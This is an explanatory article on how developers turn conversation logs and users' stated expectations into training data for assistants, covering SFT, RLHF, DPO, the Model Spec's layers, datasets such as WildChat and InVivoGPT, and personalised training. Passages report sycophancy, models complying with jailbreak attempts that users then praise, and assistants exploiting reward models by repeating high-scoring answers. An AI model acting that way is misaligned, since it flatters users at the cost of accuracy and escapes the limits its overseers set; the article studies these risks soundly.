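# Training adjustable AI behaviour on real conversations and on what users say they expect

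## How user data can shape an assistant's behaviour

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. The first stage of training, on an enormous body of text, gives the model knowledge but doesn't teach it how to respond to people. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that had been through only this first stage, completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, online gambling rules and plant breeders' rights.

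Much of the behaviour people notice in an assistant, such as how long its answers are, how warm they sound and whether it asks a question back, comes from later training. For that training, the developer needs some record of what people want. Such records include conversation logs, which are stored exchanges between real users and an assistant, and stated expectations, which are people's own descriptions, given when asked, of how an assistant should behave. Developers can use either to decide how the assistant treats everyone, or how it treats one person or group.

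### Examples and comparisons

Lambert divides later training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third method requires answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. There is no such check for whether a holiday packing list is the right length, so the other two methods mostly shape tone, length and helpfulness.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce chosen example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with one good answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. Writing or picking good answers takes time and skill. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write one. Each comparison produces a preference pair,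 which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better.

The older way to use preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by training a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant's behaviour close to what it was before this stage, because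 the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the assistant can end up repeating a few answers that happen to score well.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for SFT and rank the model's outputs for the reward model. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the ranking used 33,000, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

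Training a reliable reward model is difficult, though, and a bad one spoils everything after it. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) give this as the motive for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is training on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

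Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. The model in training assigns probability π(y|x) to answer y after prompt x. The reference model, a frozen copy made at the start of training, assigns it probability π₀(y|x). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The developer chooses the constant β, which controls how far the model may drift from the reference model.

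At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes about 1.39. With β at 1, the loss drops to 0.22, leaving little to gain from further training. With β at 0.1, it drops only to 0.63, so training keeps moving the model further from where it began.

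Algebra removes the need for a reward model in the formula. For any scoring function r, the best assistant under the drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio in the formula, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share that term, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the older method at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

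DPO needs only a file of prompts with a better and a worse answer to each, so a small research group with a collection of logs can use it. It gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's current ordering contradicts the label. This is sensible when the labels are right, but when they are guesses, the mislabelled pairs can have the most influence on training.

### Training against a written document

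A developer can also start from a behaviour specification, a written document saying how a model should behave (some developers call it a constitution when they train the model with it). OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Developers can turn such a document into training data in more than one way. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to give the text as guidelines to its researchers and to the trainers who work on RLHF, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. A language model can also label the data. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which humans supplied only a written rubric, which a model used to produce the preference data.

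By March 2026, OpenAI was describing deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over the text of its rules before it answers, as one technique among several. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that most of the worked examples in the Spec consist of a hard prompt, an answer that follows the Spec and one that does not. These examples are effectively preference pairs, like those used in the previous methods.

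The model may still not do what the document prescribes. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match the Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation, and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. A new sentence in a specification is therefore evidence of what a company intends, and someone still has to test whether the model follows it.

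### What people do and what they say

Conversation logs record how people with real needs reacted to an assistant's answers, such as by complaining, rephrasing the request, thanking the assistant or leaving. The useful part is often the follow-up feedback, meaning what a user's next message reveals about the previous answer. But users usually don't state their judgment outright, so the developer has to infer it. Logs also contain reactions only to the answers the assistant gave.

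When users state their expectations, they say directly how they think an assistant should behave. Researchers can also ask them about situations that seldom appear in conversation logs, such as how an assistant should refuse a dangerous request. However, people answer these questions without a task in front of them, so their answers may not match what they do in practice. For example, someone may sincerely want thorough answers but stop reading after three lines.

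Users' conversations and what they say they expect can conflict even if nobody has lied. Ouyang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices imply they want), ideal preferences, interests and values, any of which a developer might aim at. They aimed at the intention they could infer behind a request, and said they did so for simplicity.

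### Limits, defaults and settings

A developer who has learned something about what people want must still decide where to apply it in the assistant's behaviour. Adjustable behaviour is behaviour that a user, group or deploying business may change within fixed limits. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out what is adjustable by assigning every instruction a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence.

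| Layer | Who sets it | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | OpenAI | Nothing a business or user writes | No help with making a bomb |
| Business setting | The company that builds a product on the model | The fixed limits | A maths tutor gives hints and withholds the solution |
| User setting or request | The person using the product | The limits and the business's settings | A user asks the assistant to roast them |
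| Firm default | OpenAI | An explicit instruction from a business or user | Answering objectively |
| Loose default, or "guideline" | OpenAI | An explicit instruction, or merely context and the user's history | No swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

A default is what the assistant does when nobody has asked for anything different. What an assistant may learn from a person's history depends on whether a default is firm or loose. Tone and format can change in response to a hint, but truthfulness and objectivity, in OpenAI's words, "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The concern is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also commits that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. Adaptation learned from one user's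 history therefore belongs only in the bottom row of the table.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for more judgment where instructions run out. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the order of authority and the red-line commitments essentially unchanged. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. That probably makes preference data more important, since the document no longer settles the length and tone of an answer.

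The new version also has rules for handling what an assistant remembers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, describes several of them. The model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

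### A packing list

An invented example shows how much these rules leave open. A user asks for a packing list for a week in Lisbon, and the assistant produces forty items under six headings. The user replies, "shorter, and I'm travelling with a baby". The assistant writes a list of fifteen items, including nappies and a sling, and the user leaves.

For an SFT example, the developer can use both of the user's messages as the prompt and the fifteen-item list as the target answer. Attaching that list to the first message alone would be a mistake. The user mentioned the baby only in the second message, so leaving out nappies was not an error in the first answer. A model trained on the list and the first message alone would learn to include nappies for people who have not mentioned a child.

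"Shorter" is different, because it can mean that the first answer was too long. The developer could then make a preference pair with the original request as the prompt, a short list without the baby things as the better answer, and the forty-item list as the worse one. Training on this pair pushes the model towards short lists from the outset. But the developer could also keep both messages in the prompt and compare a short list for a family with a long one. That pair teaches the model to follow a request for brevity and doesn't directly affect the length of first answers. What the model learns from "shorter" therefore depends on whether the developer includes that message in the prompt.

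In both pairs, the user saw a long list and asked for something else. They did not choose between the two lists, and it is unknown whether they liked what came next.

The exchange also suggests either a loose default that a specification could apply to everyone, such as "Keep packing lists to about fifteen items unless the user asks for more," or a setting for this user, such as "Prefers short lists." The message alone doesn't show which is better, but other records might. If most people who receive the forty-item list ask for less, the list is too long and the default should change. If this user also asks for shorter recipes and emails, a personal setting makes sense. The user may also just have been reading on a phone while holding a baby, in which case neither change is right. If a surveyor had asked them the week before, they might well have said that a packing list should be complete.

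Both OpenAI and users can adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. In May 2026 OpenAI changed the default by updating one of its models to give fewer overly long answers. Users can pick a base style and tone and tune traits such as warmth for themselves, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes* for January 2026.

The new Spec's caution about one-off requests would keep "shorter" out of this user's lasting preferences, but it doesn't cover what happens if the conversation enters a training set. In pooled training, where one model is trained on everybody's preferences together, a preference pair built on the original request slightly shifts the default for all users, including those who wanted forty items.

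### What the evidence has to answer

Training a model on feedback such as "shorter" will make its lists shorter, but not necessarily more useful. Finding out whether the feedback helped people requires comparing the model with the same model trained without it, using a judge who does not simply reward brevity.

In the 2022 work, neither the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts nor the contractors who judged the answers represented everyone who would later use such a model. OpenAI had admitted the customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they could not see where an answer would be used.

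The contractors who compared outputs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that adapt to particular groups, but did not say who should decide which groups count.

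## What conversation logs contain and whom they represent

The companies that run AI assistants hold the largest conversation logs and seldom release them. Most published research therefore relies on a few collections that outsiders put together. Who is represented in each collection depends largely on how the team found its conversations.

### How researchers got the conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to two chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in exchange for the right to publish the chats. They hosted both on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that their data could be published. Each record contains the text, the time, the model, the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed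 IP address, a scrambled version of the number that identifies an internet connection. Researchers usually treat each hashed address as one user. The records have no field for age, gender or occupation.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws its conversations from the team's own free website, where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. Each record has a conversation number, the model's name, the text, the language and the output of an automatic check for harmful content. Records have no user identifier or timestamp, so other researchers can't tell whether two conversations came from the same person or which came first. The team also held back the votes visitors cast when comparing models.

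ShareGPT began as a browser extension that let people share their ChatGPT conversations. Consent is less clear here. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) treats use of the extension as agreement to collection, while the interview script of a privacy study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), refers to "leaked conversations like ShareGPT". Someone who shares a chat with a colleague has not clearly agreed to help train a model. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer collection of the same type, with 142,808 conversations from public links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. It runs to October 2025, but it too contains only conversations that people chose to share.

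Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected InVivoGPT, the dataset in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, using the European Union's GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The team recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and paid each $5 to request their conversation history and donate it. The donors gave explicit consent and stated their age, gender and country. Most of them presumably wrote most of their messages before they had heard of the study. WildChat's users knew from the start that strangers might read their messages, and may have written differently because of it. The InVivoGPT team does not share its data with third parties, so nobody else can check it or train on it. The team will delete the data within three years of finishing the research.

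| Collection | Period | Conversations | People | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 IP addresses | Age, gender, occupation |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 IP addresses, not released | User identifier, timestamp, votes |
| ShareGPT | To mid-2023 | About 94,000 | Not reported | Everything users kept to themselves |
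| InVivoGPT | December 2022 to January 2026 | 138,231 | 300 known donors | Light users, public access |

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends WildChat to July 2025. Its public version leaves out conversations that an automatic check flagged as toxic, while a restricted version keeps them. Two studies of "WildChat" may therefore be based on rather different conversations.

The collections also differ in why people were talking to the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for browsing such logs, reports a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat,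 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. ShareGPT's figure is most likely low because people do not share chats that would embarrass them.

### How often users react to an answer

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages by type. Opening requests made up 27.07% and new requests 40.40%. Another 26.51% were re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refined the request, added a clarification or commented on the answer. In 4.77%, the user repeated the request without adding anything. Praise made up 1.25%, so re-attempts with feedback were about 21 times as common.

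Excluding opening requests, which can't contain feedback, re-attempts with feedback made up 36% of user messages. After the fifth turn, they made up 83.15%. People who got what they wanted have mostly left by then, so the higher share does not mean that assistants get worse as conversations go on.

It is not entirely clear which conversations these percentages cover. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 user messages, so opening requests should make up about 39% of user messages. The reported 27% suggests that Jin and colleagues left out many of the conversations with only one user message, which are more than half of the collection. Across all of WildChat, feedback would then make up less than a quarter of user messages.

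*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from WildFeedback, a dataset that other researchers extracted from WildChat, in which 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations (just under 4%) contain feedback. Counting conversations instead of messages explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from what each team accepted as feedback. Jin and colleagues counted any clarification of the request. A developer who needs feedback that clearly judges the answer will find far less, and much of it is vague, such as "The flow is not natural", which Sharma and colleagues quote. They interviewed 16 regular users about why they give so little useful feedback, and found obstacles in establishing common ground with the assistant, verifying its answers, communicating and giving enough information.

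### Five kinds of feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at feedback more closely, using a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) with one category for praise and four for complaints. The replies below are invented and continue the Lisbon packing list example.

| Type | What the user does | Possible reply to the forty-item list |
|---|---|---|
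| Praise | Expresses satisfaction | "Great, that's everything" |
| Rephrasing | Puts the same request another way | "By packing list I mean hand luggage" |
| Complaint without correction | Points out that the answer is wrong | "That's not right" |
| Complaint with correction | Also gives the remedy | "Too long, cut it to fifteen" |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the answer left out | "Which plug adapter?" |

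In practice, some messages are hard to categorise. The question about the adapter may be a complaint about a gap in the list, or the user may be happy with the list and moving on. The original reply, "shorter, and I'm travelling with a baby", contains both a correction and a new fact. Liu and colleagues gave every message one label, and where types of complaint overlapped, they ranked complaints with a correction first. Under that rule, the label would record the correction but not the fact that the user is travelling with a baby.

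They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and had already been used in the 2024 study of feedback. They took the other 34 from WildChat, choosing that number to get a similar amount of feedback from each source. The sample is good for testing a detector, but not for estimating how common feedback is in general.

Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories. So people can recognise feedback fairly consistently, but they agree less on its specific type.

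### Why automatic detection falls short

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label feedback, with written instructions and worked examples. On the fully labelled conversations, its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%. For every 100 messages in which the human annotators saw feedback, the model found 36 and wrongly flagged 23 other messages. Recall rose to 69% on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, but raw logs are not divided into such excerpts.

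The accuracy figures in the same table are inconsistent. The paper gives 41.6% for the two-way choice between feedback and no feedback, and 55.4% for the three-way choice between praise, complaint and neither. If both figures come from the same predictions on the same messages, the two-way accuracy cannot be lower. A message correctly labelled as praise or complaint is still correctly labelled when the two categories merge into "feedback", so merging can only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged.

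The likely explanation, based on the detailed results in the appendix, is that the two tests scored different sets of messages, which would make their accuracy figures incomparable. Feedback makes up 67% of the messages in the two-way test but only about 25% in the three-way test, an estimate worked out from that test's averages. The two-way result is poor in any case, since a program that always answered "feedback" would have been right 67% of the time.

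Errors in a model's labels can distort frequencies like those above. In the two-way test, the model flagged 39% of messages while people marked 67%, so a count based on its labels would have been far too low. Jin and colleagues used a larger model and different categories, so their error may be smaller or run the other way. But their figure of 26.51% also comes from a model's labels, and the method isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places.

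### What users praise, and when they leave

Liu and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about using praised answers as training examples. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 prompts whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them all with an automatic toxicity detector. The praised group was slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users thanking the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

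The effect was small, and the groups came from the same unreliable detector. In the three-way test, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. If those errors were random, they would make a real difference look smaller, but nobody has shown that they were random. Reading actual examples gave stronger evidence, though it can't show how often this happens.

Praise also meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise scored highest on a rubric for clear and demanding requests, which is consistent with users being pleased with good work. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, such prompts scored lowest. Many were attempts to trick the model into producing what it would normally refuse (jailbreaks), and the users were praising the model to encourage it.

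Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up under 3% of answers in every group, with no meaningful difference between praised and criticised answers. Some users who meet a refusal, however, leave without complaining. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect by comparing what users did after a model refused a risky prompt with what they did after the same model, by chance, complied with a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 pairings of a model and a set of conversations with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimates assume that no hidden feature of the prompt affects both the refusal and the user's decision to stay, and Kireyev tested how strong such a feature would have to be to overturn them.

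Users may therefore write praise when an AI complies with an improper request and write nothing when it refuses. A developer who trains only on what users wrote will see the praise but miss the reaction to the refusal.

### Who the users are

Zhao and colleagues warn that most WildChat users probably have some connection to IT, since those are the people who visit Hugging Face. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have attracted people with something to hide. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. These are the teams' impressions, and without demographic records nobody can measure how far the users differ from the general public.

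Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in WildChat-4.8M had a single conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. The log therefore holds too little about most users to support a personal setting.

At the other extreme, a few addresses account for a large share of the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 hashed addresses from the public version of WildChat-4.8M because their traffic looked like that of shared networks. Those addresses were fewer than 0.2% of the total but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset. Some of the later traffic came from programs sending large batches of prompts from a fixed template, for instance to translate text. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst of it.

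Individual heavy users can also shape a result. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one jailbreak prompt for erotic stories, all from 211 users. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved generating fiction, and that heavy users dominated this activity. One person came back more than 30 times with variations on a single story about a news editor. Fiction would therefore rank among the main things people want from an assistant if an analyst counted conversations, but it might not if they counted people.

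### Comparing the logs with ordinary products

Hicke and Tomlinson could check WildChat against a mainstream product because one of them works at Microsoft. They followed 11,905 randomly chosen users of Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to Microsoft's search engine, who appear to have started using it between April and September 2024. They sampled separately at each level of activity so that both light and heavy users were well represented.

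Among the lightest Copilot users, those active on ten days or fewer, 3.5% of conversations involved creative writing, 5.1% programming and 3.2% travel. Among equally light WildChat users, the figures were 21.6%, 14.5% and 0.6%. Overall, the mix of topics in WildChat was closer to that of heavy Copilot users than light ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use.

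Copilot is not a neutral baseline. Simple lookups made up 62% of tasks at the start of the period, as one might expect of a tool next to a search box, and the sample covers only the English interface. The comparison shows that the two populations differ a lot, but not which is closer to the users of a third product.

The evidence is thinner for ChatGPT itself. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compares 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat with OpenAI's published figures on worldwide ChatGPT use. The WildChat conversations were more often about work, and users more often wanted the assistant to produce something than to answer a question or just talk. This is consistent with WildChat over-representing experienced users, but some of the difference may reflect how Australians use ChatGPT, since the study compares one country with the whole world.

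InVivoGPT is a second source of ChatGPT conversations. Its conversations average 6.0 turns, against 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M and 2.6 among WildChat's heavy users, and the most common topics are health and personal finance. People evidently have longer and more personal exchanges in their own accounts than on a public research page. But Karnam and colleagues admitted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, a threshold that only 837 WildChat users would meet. The donors are therefore also practised users, and they were willing to sell their chat history for a few dollars. They were 61% male, and half lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries.

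Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, while the population as a whole changed about three times as much, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A default that suits last year's log can therefore become outdated as new people join, even if existing users' preferences stay the same.

Users also adapt to the assistant they have. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Most settled into a pattern within a few sessions, then began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the new model was the cause. If it was, some of what looks like preference in a log is a workaround. A user who learned to write "in detail" because GPT-3.5 was too brief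 may keep typing it to a model that would give detailed answers anyway.

### Counting people instead of conversations

People differ even over how long answers should be. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. The model classified 36.0% as wanting concise answers and 49.9% as wanting expansive ones, with no clear preference in the rest. When preferences are this divided, the overall preference found in the logs depends heavily on which users talk most.

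Suppose 100 people produce 1,000 conversations, with ten heavy users producing 600 of them, and each person's conversations consistently reflect their own taste.

| Group | People | Conversations | Share wanting terse answers | People wanting terse | Conversations favouring terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 600 | 80% | 8 | 480 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 400 | 30% | 27 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | 35 | 600 |

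Users prefer the terse answer in 60% of conversations, but only 35 of the 100 users prefer terse answers overall. A developer who pools all 1,000 conversations for training will push the default towards terseness, against the wishes of the other 65. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that matched the share of conversations would score the terse answer higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. To match the share of people, it would have to score the terse answer lower by about 0.62.

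The fix is to weight each conversation by its group's share of people divided by its group's share of conversations. The weight is 10/60, or one sixth, for heavy users and 90/40, or 2.25, for everyone else. The 480 terse conversations from heavy users then count as 80, and the 120 from everyone else count as 270. Together they make 350 out of 1,000, which is the 35% we wanted.

Whether 35% is the right target is a matter of judgment. A developer might reasonably give heavy users' wishes extra weight because they encounter the default far more often than anyone else. Using the unweighted log gives them that extra weight even if no one has decided they should have it.

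Weighting by person also requires knowing who wrote what. This is impossible with LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the release has no user identifier. It depends on hashed addresses with WildChat, and one person may have several. If each heavy user in the example appeared under six addresses, the log would seem to contain 150 people, 75 of whom wanted terse answers, and the corrected figure would be 50% instead of 35%. Shared addresses cause the opposite error by making several people, such as everyone in an office, count as one.

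Groups that barely appear in the data are harder to correct for. Only four of the 300 InVivoGPT donors were 65 or older. If people of that age made up a fifth of an assistant's users, each of the four would account for 5% of the weighted result. The estimate would then depend on whether those four, who were recruited through a website for paid studies, resembled other people their age.

Weighting cannot account for people who never appear in the logs, because they have no conversations to weight. Suppose the assistant in the example is also meant to serve another 100 people who have never used it. The share of all 200 who want terse answers could be anywhere from 17.5%, if none of the second 100 want them, to 67.5%, if all of them do. Someone would have to ask the second 100 to narrow that range, because more conversations from the first 100 would not help.

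## Methods for turning conversations into training data

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already training chatbots on the chatbots' own conversations. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built one that estimated how satisfied the other person was during a conversation. If the person seemed satisfied, the chatbot used their replies as new examples to imitate, and otherwise it asked for feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found such reactions in about 30% of conversations in existing logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the answers that users had received well. But users rarely praise answers, and newer methods rely mostly on complaints.

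A developer learns from a complaint that an answer was bad, but SFT and DPO need a good one. A language model writes the good answer in most of the methods below. The last two, WildReward and self-distillation, need only the original answer and the user's reaction to it.

### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One version of it, user-guided rewrites, has five steps:

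1. GPT-4o finds the messages in which a user tries again with feedback, such as a request for more detail.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in training, revises its previous answer using that message. Its instructions are not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks, to stay within safety guidelines whatever the user suggests, and not to mention the feedback.
3. The revision and the original answer form a preference pair, with the revision marked as better.
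4. A language model goes through the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how this person likes the assistant to respond. The result is a persona summary, a short text describing one user's preferences.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, with the persona summary in the prompt.

The formula is the DPO loss from the first section with the persona summary p added to every term:

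loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x,p) / π₀(y⁺|x,p) ) − log( π(y⁻|x,p) / π₀(y⁻|x,p) ) ] )

In personalised training, one model learns to answer different users differently. If many training pairs include a user summary that mentions brevity and a better answer that is short, the model can learn to be brief when the summary calls for it, rather than with everyone.

Jin and colleagues kept English conversations of up to ten turns. They included only users who had between three and 100 conversations and who gave meaningful feedback, as judged by a language model. The rewrites come from 1,268 users, fewer than 1% of the IP addresses in WildChat.

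The pairs are also mismatched, because the users never read the rejected answers. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. If ChatGPT listed forty items and Llama listed twelve, the user's request for a shorter list no longer makes sense.

Filtering removes some of these bad pairs. Jin and colleagues scored both answers with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and threw out any rewrite that scored below the original. They also kept only pairs in which the rejected answer had a length of at least 1,878 (the paper gives no unit) and a score of at least −1, and the two scores differed by no more than 1. They reason that short or very poor rejected answers, and large gaps, tend to come from unclear prompts. Training on unfiltered pairs improved the results by 2.5 points on their test with real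 users' requests and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. Filtering raised both gains to roughly 20 points, though the paper's text and tables give slightly different figures.

In the packing-list example, Llama would cut the forty items to fifteen and add nappies and a sling. Both lists would serve as answers to the original request, which doesn't mention a baby. This is the mistake described in the first section. The persona summary helps with "shorter", since it may well include a preference for short lists. It probably won't help with the baby, because it covers how the user wants the assistant to respond, not the user's circumstances. The filters might also remove the pair, since a plain list of forty items could easily fall short of the minimum length if that is measured in characters.

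To test the trained models, Jin and colleagues chose 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each and held back each user's last five. At every turn in those five, an LLM judge (a language model that decides which of two answers is better) compared the trained model's answer with ChatGPT's original. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
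|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B as released) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without persona summaries | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with persona summaries | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

User-guided rewrites raised the overall score by 19.5 points, but having a model answer the same requests afresh, without the feedback, raised it by 13.8. Including the persona summary in the prompt during the test raised the "fits the user" score from 54.6 to 62.5 and the overall score from 52.0 to 54.9.

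The judge also worked from a persona summary, which it wrote using the same instructions that Jin and colleagues used for training. A model can therefore do well by suiting that kind of summary, even if its answers don't suit the person. Ten people each compared answers at 50 turns, and they preferred the rewrite-trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. However, they were judging on behalf of strangers. Trials in which people judge answers to their own requests come later.

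### Ranking answers with a persona summary

Many requests get no follow-up that would help with a rewrite. For these, Jin and colleagues use a version of RLHI called user-based rewards. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and Athene-RM-8B scores each one given the persona summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. The model writes new candidates as it trains, a method called online DPO.

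In the packing example, the model would write 64 lists for Lisbon, and the reward model should score short ones higher if the summary mentions brevity. Nappies would appear only if the summary mentioned the baby, so this version mostly avoids the mistake above. However, it uses the user's reaction to the forty-item list only if the summary includes it.

Training with user-based rewards raised Llama's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 20.9% to 77.9%, the highest benchmark score in the study. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The score is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer answers. The same training without persona summaries reached 77.0%, so almost all of the improvement came from the reward model and the 64 attempts. It is unsurprising that persona summaries added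 little, since AlpacaEval's questions don't come with a user history.

Without the length correction, the model trained with persona summaries won 83.4% of comparisons, and the one trained without them won 73.3%. The summaries seem to have made answers longer, which would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that more WildChat users want expansive answers than concise ones. A developer might not want this side effect in a default.

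Jin and colleagues also tried user-guided rewrites on mathematics, where average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They simulated the users by taking 10,000 incorrect solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and generating messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The simulated user never gave the right answer but always knew where the first mistake was, whereas real users who need help with a problem often don't. The results don't include a model trained on fresh solutions without the hint, so it's unclear how much the hint contributed.

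DPO on the pairs worked better than SFT on the better answers alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to SFT having no bad answers to learn from. A dataset drawn from 1,268 people also gave better results than one of the same size drawn from ten.

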